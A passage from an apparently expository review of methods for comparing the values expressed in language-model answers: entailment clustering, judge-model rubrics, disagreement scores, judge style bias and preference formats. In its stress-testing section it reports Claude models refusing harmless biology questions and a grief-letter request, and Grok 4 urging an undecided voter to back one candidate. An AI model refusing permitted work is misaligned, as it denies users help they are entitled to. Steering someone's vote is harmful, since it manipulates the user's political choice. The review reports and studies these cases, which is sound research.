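The weight of 3 is arbitrary, and a different weight would give a different score. Reporting the counts themselves is safer: two matches, one contradiction (on the verdict) and nothing missing. G and H accept the same values, so they probably either rank them differently or disagree about a fact that neither mentions, such as whether safeguards work. The next question is which of these explains the contradiction.

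### A missing claim is not a denied one

The fourth step needs a test for whether two claims mean the same thing. One option is two-way entailment, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, used to measure how unsure a model is of its answer. A model that wavers between "Paris" and "It's Paris" isn't unsure about the capital of France, so they wanted to group answers by meaning before measuring the uncertainty. Their procedure works like this:

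1. Sample several answers to the same question, typically ten.
2. Put the question in front of each answer, because "Paris" alone doesn't state anything.
3. Take the first answer in each existing group and use an entailment model to check whether it entails the new answer, and whether the new answer entails it. If both are true, the new answer joins that group. If it fits no group, it starts its own.
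4. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group *c* to get $p(c)$, and calculate the semantic entropy:

$$SE = -\sum_c p(c) \ln p(c)$$

Suppose the model gives "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 if we count these as three different answers, but only 0.33 if we group the first two, which mean the same thing. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) developed this idea into a way to detect answers that a model has arbitrarily made up.

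Calculating the entropy only requires knowing which answers mean the same thing, so the procedure puts two answers in separate groups whether their label is "neutral" or "contradiction". "Assisted dying should be legal" would be grouped separately from "Assisted dying should be illegal", which contradicts it, and also from "Patients need safeguards", which does not. A tester comparing values needs to distinguish these cases, and can easily do so using the labels the entailment model has already produced.

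| First claim towards second | Second claim towards first | How to mark the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Entailment | Equivalent |
| Entailment | Neutral | Compatible, but the first claim is more specific |
| Neutral | Neutral | Unrelated |
| Contradiction | Contradiction | Contradictory |

A claim from one answer counts as absent from the other only if it is unrelated to every claim there. Its absence shows only that the other answer didn't mention it. A model whose answer leaves out autonomy may value it, reject it or have used the space for something else.

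An older method makes this explicit. Gurukar, Ajwani and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Quantifying the Distance between Opinions*, represent each opinion as a list of subjects, each with a polarity of −1 (negative), 0 or +1 (positive). They pair up subjects with similar meanings and compare the polarities. If *M* is the set of paired subjects, the opinion distance is

$$OD = \frac{1}{2|M|} \sum_{(i,j) \in M} |\text{pol}_i - \text{pol}_j|$$

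In their example, one opinion is negative about video games and the other is positive about computer games. These two subjects form the only pair, and their polarities differ by 2, so the distance is 2/2, or 1, the maximum. "Youth" appears in only one opinion, so it doesn't affect the score. If two opinions have no subjects in common, the distance is undefined, which is more accurate than reporting a disagreement.

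The method's weak point is how it computes polarity. The version that worked best adds up the positive and negative words in the sentence, giving words less weight the further they are from the subject. Gurukar and colleagues motivate their work with a sentence in which "Hillary looked presidential while Trump came across as manipulative", and its opposite, with the names swapped. But "presidential" is closer to "Trump" than "manipulative" is. If we divide each word's strength by the square root of its distance from the subject, as they do, the method gets this pair right only if "manipulative" is between 1.4 and 2 times as strong as "presidential". Otherwise both politicians get the same polarity in both sentences, and the calculated distance between the two opposed opinions is 0.

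Even so, opinion distance worked better overall than text similarity. The researchers grouped opinions on 18 topics and compared the groups with human labels, using an index where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Two versions of opinion distance averaged 0.20 and 0.22, while no text-similarity method averaged above 0.09. On hydroelectric dams, though, simple word matching scored 0.47, better than both versions of opinion distance, partly because the two sides used different words.

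Two-way entailment also has problems. *Semantic Uncertainty* reports that the entailment model matched human labels on 92.7% of 300 trivia answers and about 95% of 300 reading-comprehension answers, but its accuracy fell to 61% when the sampling settings produced garbled answers. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) objects that the test is all or nothing. Two accurate descriptions of what happens when ice is heated can fail it because they present the information in a different order. The paper proposes averaging cosine similarities instead, which would bring back the problem with reversed stances. Splitting the descriptions into single claims before testing them would solve the ordering problem without bringing that one back.

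The choice of grouping method may not matter much for ordinary answers. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared two entailment methods and an embedding method with groups made by a person, and all three matched the person's grouping on roughly 80 to 90% of pairs.

### One moral rule per answer

*SaGE* (Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues, 2024) is an early attempt to extract values before comparing answers. It reduces each answer to one "rule of thumb", a short general judgement about right and wrong behaviour, instead of listing every claim. The researchers took 10,000 moral questions, had a language model write five paraphrases of each, and collected answers from 11 models. A language model then read each question and answer and wrote the rule behind the answer. If a model's rules stay the same across paraphrases, its answers count as morally consistent.

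The comparison itself still uses embeddings. The method embeds the rules, measures the cosine distance between them and combines the average distance with an entropy. An early draft, *Measuring Moral Inconsistencies in Large Language Models* (2024), gives this formula:

$$\text{score} = 1 - D \cdot \left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

Here *D* is the average distance between rules, and $p_i$ is rule *i*'s share of the total distance. If five rules are all 0.2 apart, each share is 1/5, the entropy is 1.61 and the score is 0.68. As the rules become identical, the score approaches 1. The formula printed in the final paper is based on similarity. It must contain a mistake, because it would give identical rules a score of at least 2, and the paper reports no score above 0.681.

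To check the metric, annotators judged whether pairs of answers to 500 questions meant the same thing. The table shows how well each score correlated with their judgements, first when calculated on the answers and then on the extracted rules.

| Metric | On answers | On rules | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| ROUGE | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| BERTScore | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
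| SaGE | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.03 |

The improvement from using rules is small, though Bonagiri and colleagues call it significant. With 500 questions, a single correlation of this size has a standard error of about 0.03, as large as the biggest gain. The draft reported a much larger gain, from 0.56 to 0.70, with the same correlations for the answers, so the benefit of extraction seems to depend heavily on details of the set-up.

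The annotators also judged whether answers had the same meaning, not whether they expressed the same values. If extraction works as intended, two answers with different verdicts could produce the same rule. The annotators would mark that pair as different, which would lower the correlation even though the method had worked correctly.

Extraction can also add ideas that aren't in the answer. In one of the examples that show the model how to write rules, the question is when it's worth fighting a losing battle, and the answer is never. The rule written from it is "Cowardice saves you from fights you cannot win." The answer doesn't mention cowardice, and someone who thinks fighting a losing battle is pointless may not think retreat is cowardly.

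Some scores changed a lot after extraction. GPT-4's consistency, for example, fell from 0.64 on its answers to 0.44 on the rules extracted from them. The rules may have exposed moral differences that similar wording had hidden, or the model that extracted the rules may have been inconsistent, a risk the researchers acknowledge. A tester could check by extracting a rule from the same answer several times. If those rules vary as much as the rules from different answers, the variation comes from the extraction.

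The embeddings are also a limitation, since many encoders would place a rule and its negation close together. Comparing claims with an entailment model or a judge model would fix this more directly than a better comparison rule.

### What counts as the same argument

A judge model needs instructions on when two claims match. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses unusually strict ones. It examines whether language models make a narrower range of arguments than people do, so it had to avoid counting two essays as similar just because both were about the same question.

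They collected 1,039 short essays from 195 debates in the *New York Times* and 448 longer ones from 61 forums in the *Boston Review*. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, wrote another 23,381 essays on the same questions. A judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, extracted one main argument and a list of supporting arguments from each essay. It then compared arguments within each debate and gave each pair one of four labels:

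| Label | Meaning for main arguments |
|---|---|
| Equivalent | The same position in different words |
| Strong overlap | The same core proposal, with additions on one or both sides |
| Weak overlap | The same stance, but different central proposals or reasons |
| Different | No shared stance, or opposing positions |

Sharing a topic never counts as overlap. The researchers also told the judge not to count shared support for a goal named in the question. They didn't apply this rule consistently. In one of their worked examples, two proposals for reducing car traffic get "weak overlap" because both aim to reduce it. Supporting arguments that share a value word such as "fairness" or "safety" match only if they also make the same concrete point. They can match even if the essays reach opposite conclusions, which a comparison of G and H requires.

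The researchers then measured how many arguments were unique, meaning that they had no equivalent or strongly overlapping partner. Larger groups produce more matches by chance, so they calculated what to expect in samples of equal size. In a group of *N* arguments, one with *d* matches is unique in a random sample of *m* with probability

$$\binom{N-1-d}{m-1} \Big/ \binom{N-1}{m-1}$$

For example, if two of nine writers make the same argument, each has one match. If a sample of five includes one of them, the chance that the other is missing is 35/70, or 0.5. Averaging this chance over all the arguments gives the unique rate.

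| Arguments compared | Unique among people | Unique among models |
|---|---|---|
| Main arguments, *New York Times* | 65.3% | 3.4% |
| Main arguments, *Boston Review* | 78.6% | 18.4% |
| Supporting arguments in essays with the same main argument, *New York Times* | 41.0% | 9.1% |

The design probably exaggerates the gap. Each model wrote several essays per question, but the researchers kept only one representative main argument per model, which removes its less typical ideas. The human writers were invited contributors, and editors presumably chose them partly because they would say different things. When the researchers asked for a varied set of essays, between 45% (GPT) and 82% (Gemini) of a model's main arguments were unique within its own set. Still, these choices are unlikely to explain the whole gap, which is more than 60 points.

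The labels are fairly reliable if the tester only needs to know whether two arguments substantially overlap. On 100 pairs of main arguments, the judge agreed with each of two human annotators 93% of the time on that question, but only 69% and 63% of the time on the exact label. The labels for supporting arguments can be inconsistent. When the judge labeled *x* equivalent to *y*, and *y* equivalent to *z*, it labeled *x* equivalent to *z* only 67.3% of the time. A tester who builds groups from these labels may therefore group two claims that nobody would match directly.

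For measuring disagreement in values, the main drawback is the label "different", which applies both when one essay calls carbon trading ineffective and another calls it the only effective policy, and when two essays make unrelated arguments. This is harmless when counting unique arguments, but it again fails to separate denying a claim from not mentioning it. Kim and colleagues labelled stance separately in 97 yes-or-no debates, and a tester could combine the two labels to tell opposed arguments from unrelated ones.

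The rule on value words prevents a bland phrase from counting as agreement, but it can also discard a value that both models hold. For example, the judge might not match the claims about autonomy in G and H, because neither answer says what autonomy requires. The study found that models' supporting arguments were often more general than people's, which were more likely to name a specific case or remedy. Without the rule, two vague answers would match more easily than two specific ones.

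In *LLM Tropes*, Wright, Arora and colleagues (2024) looked for recurring justifications without judging pairs of answers. They had six open models respond to the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, an online political quiz, under many prompts and personas. They separated the roughly 70,000 free-text responses into those that supported a proposition and those that opposed it. They then split the responses into sentences, grouped sentences with similar embeddings and filtered out bare verdicts such as "I agree with the proposition". This left 584 recurring justifications, most of which came from at least two models. One was that marijuana is less harmful than other legal substances.

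Separating the stances first prevents the worst error embeddings make, which is grouping opposed sentences together. But the researchers justify this step by assuming that the two sides are unlikely to use the same justification, and G and H do use the same one. Their method would put "autonomy matters" in two separate groups. The separation also limits what one of their main findings shows. On social issues, 32 justifications appeared whether the model was playing someone on the far left, on the far right or in the political mainstream. Because the groups never cross stances, each of these justifications came from responses on the same side of its proposition, so the overlap shows common ground between personas but not between opposing verdicts.

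The method also finds only common reasons. Wright and colleagues discarded 95% of the sentences because they didn't belong to a group of suitable size, so the method would miss an unusual justification even if it showed the clearest difference in values.

A judge can also compare ideas directly, without first splitting the answers into claims. In *IDEAlign*, Nam, Langlois and colleagues (2026) gave education specialists three comments on the same lesson or student essay and asked which one differed most in substance from the other two. They then compared 36 automatic measures with the specialists' choices, scoring each by its distance from them, from 0 (perfect agreement) to 1 (no agreement). On comments about mathematics lessons, GPT-4.1 scored 0.54 and two embedding models scored 0.65, the same as random guessing.

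That comparison puts embeddings at a disadvantage, because the judge could choose the same comment every time, while the researchers had to turn the embeddings' similarities into probabilities. Suppose comments *x* and *y* have a similarity of 0.9, *x* and *z* 0.8, and *y* and *z* 0.7. *z* is clearly the odd one out, but the conversion gives it a probability of only 0.9/2.4, or 0.375. If every specialist chose *z*, the distance would be 0.62, barely better than guessing. The result therefore doesn't show how often embeddings rank the right comment as the odd one out.

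The judge also made many errors, matching the specialists' majority choice on 71% of the easy mathematics cases and 44% of the hard ones, where guessing would get 33%. It seemed less sensitive to style. When Nam and colleagues rewrote two informal comments in a formal style, five embedding models' similarity scores rose by 17 to 82%, while two judges' scores changed by 5% or less. Two comments are very little evidence, though, and none of this work concerned moral questions.

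### Where claim matching goes wrong

Splitting an answer into separate claims can change its meaning. "If safeguards worked, assisted dying should be legal" may become "Assisted dying should be legal", which the model might reject. "Supporters say that patients have a right to choose" may lose "Supporters say that", which turns a reported view into the model's own. In *Argument Collapse*, one researcher checked 30 human essays and found that all the main arguments and all 134 supporting arguments matched the text. But those writers were mostly defending their own position. A chatbot's balanced answer is likely to contain more conditions and reported views, so claims taken from such answers need to be checked separately.

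How finely the answers are split into claims also affects the score. G and H have an overlap of 0.67 if "patients need safeguards" is one claim. Suppose both had listed the safeguards as a waiting period, a second doctor and a written request. Splitting these into three claims would give four matches out of five, or 0.80, though the answers would express the same values. The tester should fix the level of detail in advance, or group the claims by the value they support before counting.

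"Ought" statements raise a further difficulty. Entailment is about truth, and if moral judgements mainly express attitudes, as Stevenson thought, it isn't obvious what it means for one to make another true. A tester can set that question aside and ask whether someone could consistently accept both claims, but an entailment model may still confuse several relations:

- "Assisted dying is wrong" and "Assisted dying should be legal" are compatible, because people can think that the law should permit something wrong.
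- "Doctors have no duty to help" is weaker than "Doctors have a duty not to help". The second entails the first if duties never conflict, but the first doesn't entail the second.
- "We ought to respect patients' choices" and "We ought to protect patients from pressure" can conflict in a particular case without contradicting each other as general principles.

The accuracy figures in *Semantic Uncertainty* come from factual questions, so they don't show how well an entailment model handles these pairs. Before relying on one, a tester could write a few dozen such pairs, label them by hand and count the model's errors on each type.

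Answers sometimes rely on values they don't state. For example, the answer "Independent checks don't prevent pressure, so assisted dying should stay illegal" depends on the unstated idea that the law shouldn't expose patients to pressure. If another answer states this idea, a strict comparison will mark the value as absent from the first, although both rely on it.

A tester can ask a language model to fill in the missing premise, which is roughly what SaGE does. But more than one premise may fit. The answer might rest on concern for patients' autonomy, or on the view that preventing wrongful deaths matters more than autonomy. A model that always supplies the most familiar premise would make answers with different values look alike. The tester should therefore mark such premises as inferred and, where possible, check them with a follow-up question. Here, the tester could ask whether it would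 be acceptable for a few patients to be pressured into dying if legalisation let many more die as they wished.

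## Scoring answers on named values

When an answer relies on an unstated value, a tester can name the value and ask a judge model how strongly the answer favours it. The two earlier answers that opposed assisted dying for conflicting reasons have the same stance label, but the one that dismissed the patient's wish should score low on patient autonomy, and the one that treated it as decisive should score high. Scores on two values can also show which one an answer ranks higher. For example, an answer that puts the patient's choice ahead of protecting vulnerable people might get 5 for autonomy and 2 for protection.

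### A list of values from real conversations

The tester first needs a list of values. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, built one from 700,000 conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, during one week in February 2025. They kept the 308,210 conversations in which the answers depended more on interpretation than on facts, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet name the values in each. They define a value as any consideration about what is good or right that guides a model's response, even if the model never mentions it. For example, if a user complains that a job doesn't suit them and the model suggests reshaping the role, that counts as "personal agency".

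This produced 3,307 values. The researchers grouped them by their embeddings into 266 clusters, then 26, then five: practical, epistemic, social, protective and personal. Human reviewers found that the extracted values accurately represented the conversations 98.8% of the time, but they might have accepted other values for the same conversations too.

Some of the values are close to style. The five most common were helpfulness, professionalism, transparency, clarity and thoroughness. A longer answer could easily score higher on thoroughness than a shorter one without disagreeing with it on any moral question.

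### From a pair of values to a disagreement score

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, used this list to find questions that divide models. Their procedure has six steps:

1. Draw 150,000 random pairs of values, and have a language model write a user's question that sets each pair against each other.
2. Rewrite each question twice, so that the user leans heavily towards one value and then towards the other. This gave more than 410,000 scenarios, of which about 300,000 were different enough from one another to keep.
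3. Collect an answer to each scenario from 12 models: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.
4. Have Claude 4 Opus write a rubric for each of the two values. The rubric describes seven ways of answering that question, from extremely opposed to the value (0) to extremely in favour of it (6).
5. Have a judge model match every answer to a level on both rubrics.
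6. Calculate the standard deviation of the models' scores for each value, and keep the larger of the two.

In one scenario, the user wants a paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely save 50% on IT costs, with no caveats. The two values are task adherence and business optimisation.

The researchers write a new rubric for every question because asking a model directly for a number often gives inconsistent scores. For a question about assisted dying, part of an invented rubric for patient autonomy might look like this:

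| Score | Way of answering |
|---|---|
| 0 | Treat the patient's wishes as irrelevant |
| 2 | Acknowledge the patient's wishes, but let other concerns override them |
| 3 | Neither favour nor oppose autonomy |
| 5 | Treat the patient's choice as the main consideration |
| 6 | Treat the patient's choice as the only consideration |

If $r_i^{v}$ is model *i*'s score on value *v*, the disagreement among a set of models *M* on question *x* is

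$$D(x, M) = \max_{v \in \{v_1, v_2\}} \text{SD}\big(\{r_i^{v}\}_{i \in M}\big)$$

Suppose six models score 5 on autonomy and six score 2. The mean is 3.5 and every model is 1.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is 1.5. If the scores for protecting vulnerable people vary less, *D* is 1.5, which is the researchers' threshold for high disagreement.

A standard deviation of 1.5 guarantees that at least two models are three or more points apart. But the standard deviation can stay below 1.5 when a single model differs sharply from the rest. If eleven models score 5 and one scores 0, it is only 1.38. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked separately for outliers, which they defined as answers scoring at least four points away from those of at least nine of the other eleven models. Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the most outliers. Grok's included telling an undecided voter to choose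 Kamala Harris, while several Claude models declined to write a grieving user a letter in the voice of their dead father.

In more than 220,000 of the 300,000 scenarios, at least one pair of models disagreed significantly. More than 70,000 showed high divergence across most models. The researchers designed the questions to divide the models, and in about two-thirds of the scenarios the user pushes for one side, so these counts don't estimate how often models disagree in ordinary use.

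The judge's errors also tend to raise the count. If the true standard deviation were 1.4 and the judge's errors were independent with a standard deviation of 0.6, the measured standard deviation would be about $\sqrt{1.4^2 + 0.6^2}$, or 1.52, just over the threshold. Keeping the larger of two standard deviations adds to this effect, because errors in either one can push the result over the threshold.

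The scores do carry some signal, however. Zhang and colleagues checked answers from the five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. All five failed to comply in 9.7% of the scenarios where they disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of those where they disagreed least. Three judge models decided compliance by majority vote, with only moderate agreement (0.42). That figure applies only to the compliance judgements, so it can't be used as the reliability of the 0–6 value scores.

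A large gap in scores can have causes other than how models weigh values. Claude 4 Opus refused many harmless biology questions that Claude 4 Sonnet answered, including a request for a study plan in synthetic biology. The researchers attribute this mainly to a safety classifier that Anthropic had added to Opus, which is another reason to score refusals separately.

### Which values each model family expresses

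To compare model families, Zhang and colleagues instead had Claude 4 Opus name the values that each model expressed more distinctively than the others in each high-disagreement scenario. They then used embeddings to assign each named value to one of the 26 clusters in Huang and colleagues' list, and counted how often each model expressed values from each cluster.

| Models | Values they expressed more often |
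|---|---|
| Claude | Ethical responsibility, intellectual integrity |
| Gemini and Grok | Emotional depth, critical thinking |
| OpenAI | Efficiency, professional and technical excellence |

On other values, such as business effectiveness and social equity, models from the same company didn't cluster clearly. Some individual models still expressed a value 4.5 times as often as others.

Style could explain part of this pattern. A short answer may look efficient and a warm one may look emotionally deep, even if both give the same advice for the same reasons. The counts also show which values a model expresses more noticeably than the others do, so a value that all twelve models express strongly might hardly appear.

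### What else can move a judge's score

The judge in Zhang and colleagues' procedure reads all twelve answers in one prompt, each under the name of the model that wrote it. It could therefore score an answer partly by comparing it with the others, or by what it has learned about the model. In a related set-up, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, had six judges rate the same answer with and without seeing what other participants had said about the question. The extra context changed the ratings, in opposite directions for different judges. A tester can avoid both problems by removing the names and scoring each answer alone. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), a test of the values that AI agents act on, hid the models' identities from the psychologists who did the rating for its human checks.

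The numbers used on the scale also affect scores. In *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026), GPT-5-mini rated the same answers on several numerical scales. After conversion to a common range, 24% of the scores from one scale differed by more than 10 points from those on a five-point scale. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that scores also shift with the order in which the prompt lists the levels. A written description of each level may help, but these results make it risky to compare 0–6 scores from one study with scores on another scale.

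### Judges and the style of an answer

Style can strongly affect which answer a judge prefers. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with formatting such as headings and bullet points. Each judge's score was the share of choices for the formatted version minus the share for the plain one, so an unbiased judge would score 0. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.68 and GPT-4o scored 0.10. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

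Judges seem steadier at identifying an answer's position than at choosing the better answer, which is a looser task. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a test that changes style and keeps stance. It uses 3,822 answers to questions that invite a stereotype, such as which of two named employees lacked stamina when one of them was tired by noon. The judge decides whether each answer picks the first person, the second or neither. The researchers then roughened the text without changing its content and counted how often the judge's decision changed. The table shows the results when they tried to alter about 30% of the words or punctuation marks.

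| Judge | Punctuation removed | Informal spelling | Both, plus typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.7% | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.7% | 1.9% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.5% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.3% | 10.6% | 12.3% |

The newer judges are fairly stable, but the weaker ones err mostly by switching from "neither" to one of the people. Those switches outnumbered the reverse by as much as 120 to 1. In a comparison of values, such a judge would mistake some abstentions for stances. Chatbots rarely make typos, though, and the study didn't vary warmth, length or formality of argument.

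A judge can also be stable because it misses real changes. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, measured both invariance and sensitivity in seven judges that assessed whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Changing a claim's register altered only 5.3% of verdicts, and changing its format altered 2.9%. But removing a hedge, so that "may improve" became "improves", changed the verdict only 21% of the time, although human annotators had agreed that the new claim went further. Verdicts changed more often, about 45% of the time, when "some" became "all" or a claim was extended to a new field. If the same holds for moral claims, a judge could give "assisted dying may be permissible" and "assisted dying is permissible" the same score.

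Fine-grained scales seem to make judges less reliable than yes-or-no questions do. In *Judge Reliability Harness* by Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), four judges did better on safety questions with two possible answers than on student essays scored from 1 to 6. One judge's accuracy on the essays fell to 40% after a paraphrase that should have left the score unchanged. However, each test used only about ten texts, and accuracy counted a score one point off as wrong. The judges' average error on the essays was less than half a point.

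### When style and values conflict

Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) varied values and style separately in *EVALUESTEER*. They studied reward models, which predict which answers people will prefer and help train chatbots, and they used the term to include ordinary language models acting as judges. GPT-4o wrote answers to 24 questions from different sides of an issue, such as the importance of family, then rewrote them to be long or short, easy or hard to read, confident or unsure, and warm or cold.

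Each model tested received a description of a user and had to choose the answer the user would prefer. The researchers based the users' values on the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about matters such as religion and authority. They also added preferences for each kind of style. Combining 18 sets of values with 16 sets of style preferences gave 288 users and 165,888 comparisons.

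With the full description, the best model chose correctly about 75% of the time. With only the relevant preferences, accuracy was above 99%, partly because the researchers had kept only the questions that GPT-4.1 answered correctly under those conditions. The models could recognise the values but often failed to pick out the relevant ones.

In the most relevant test, one answer matched the user's values but was in a style they disliked, and the other was in their preferred style but fitted their values less well. The prompt didn't specify whether values or style should come first. All six models chose the answer in the preferred style more often, by an average of 33 percentage points, or roughly two to one. The full descriptions contained about 200 statements on values and four on style, which might have made the relevant value hard to find, but the bias remained with four of each.

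Choosing style wasn't a mistake here, since a user might care more about it. The result shows that style strongly influences these models when the instructions leave room for it, but not that a judge would misread a value it had been told to score. A tester should therefore name the value and tell the judge to ignore style, then check the scores on a few answers rewritten in another style.

### Ratings, choices and written answers

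Testers can also ask a model to rate options or choose between them instead of writing an essay, so no judge has to read its prose. Each format provides different evidence about values.

| Format | Example | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | "How far do you agree that a doctor should grant a dying patient's request?" | Whether the model endorses an option on its own | Which of two endorsed options comes first |
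| Forced choice | "Should the doctor grant the request, or refuse because relatives may be pressuring the patient?" | Which option wins in this conflict | Why it wins, and whether the preference is more than a guess |
| Written answer | "What should the doctor do?" | Which considerations the model raises without prompting | Which values it holds but doesn't mention |

*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the three formats agree. It gave 35 model configurations the same 5,144 situations from four datasets. The models rated each possible response separately, chose between pairs of responses shown in both orders, and wrote their own answers. The paper described the results using psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, such as security, benevolence and self-direction.

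Ratings predicted choices moderately well. The typical model among the 17 configurations with usable data chose the response it had rated higher about 73% of the time, with ties counted as half. Ten of the 17 met all the researchers' conditions for a reliable result. Written answers matched ratings and choices less well than those two matched each other. The median correlation between a model's rankings of the ten values was 0.73 for ratings and choices, 0.43 for ratings and written answers, and 0.50 for choices and written answers.

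Part of that difference may come from the design, because the ratings and choices concern the same prepared responses, while each written answer is new text. The models can also emphasise different values in each format. For GLM-4.7, stimulation came first in the ratings, self-direction in the choices and security in the written answers, so averaging the three would give a profile that matches none of them.

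Asking models to choose between options also has problems. The order of the options affected all 18 configurations that had enough data to test, with ten favouring the first option and eight the second. The effect was usually small but reached about 16 percentage points. When the models later chose between their own written answer and a prepared one, they strongly preferred their own. This preference may reflect the answer's values, its wording or both, and the test doesn't separate them.

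### Five scorers reading the same answers

Chetvergov and colleagues also ran five automatic scorers on the same written answers. One found no values in 47% of them, while another found several values in 96%. Each agreed with a third scorer on an answer's most prominent value less than a third of the time. A tester who changed scorers could therefore find a different value in the same answer.

People also find the task hard. Three annotators labelled 200 of the answers, and their agreement on which values were present was only 0.415. This figure measures agreement about values in text, which the 0.42 in Zhang and colleagues' study does not. The scorer that gave several values to nearly every answer matched the annotators' majority best, with an AUC of 0.89, but that result covers only 91 of the answers. A second scorer reached 0.78 on all 200.

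When the researchers ranked whole models by consistency, all five scorers gave almost the same order. This agreement is weak evidence for the scorers, because the ranking was also based on the models' ratings and choices, which were the same for every scorer.

### Stated and revealed preferences

A stated preference is what someone endorses in general, and a revealed preference is what their choices imply. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) found that the gap between language models' stated and revealed preferences depends heavily on which answers the tester allows. They asked 24 models to compare 16 values in the abstract, such as truthfulness against privacy, and then to choose an action in 3,000 dilemmas where the values conflicted. They ranked the values from each set of decisions and measured the correlation between the two rankings.

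When the models had to pick a side in both the abstract comparisons and the dilemmas, the correlation varied widely from model to model. It rose for many models when the researchers let them answer "equal preference" or "depends" in the abstract comparisons and left those answers out of the ranking. For Llama 3.1 405B, for example, it rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. When the researchers allowed the same answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models.

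The models chose the neutral options in at least 48% of the abstract comparisons, and at least one model chose them every time. A forced choice would have recorded a preference in each case. Removing the neutral answers probably raised the correlation because only the firmer preferences remained. Many models then gave so few firm answers to the dilemmas that little was left to rank, so the later drop in correlation doesn't mean that the models acted against their stated values.

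An answer of "depends" is also ambiguous. It may reflect a specific condition, such as whether the patient is under pressure, or a habit of caution, like opening an essay with a hedge. A tester should allow the neutral options, report how often each model uses them, and ask what the decision depends on.

Wording can affect a model's choices as well as its essays. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) changed morally irrelevant details of a scenario, such as the names of software tools and the structure of sentences. Mistral Small 3.2's verdicts varied by as much as 71 percentage points between versions of the scenario. The frontier models in the earlier clinical study were much steadier, so a tester has to measure the effect of wording for each model.

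When a model chooses an option in a dilemma, it is still only reporting what it would do. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) required 20 models to carry out the tasks they chose, and found that their preferences among questions and occupational tasks were broadly similar. This method is harder to apply to moral questions, because researchers can't let a model decide whether a real patient dies.
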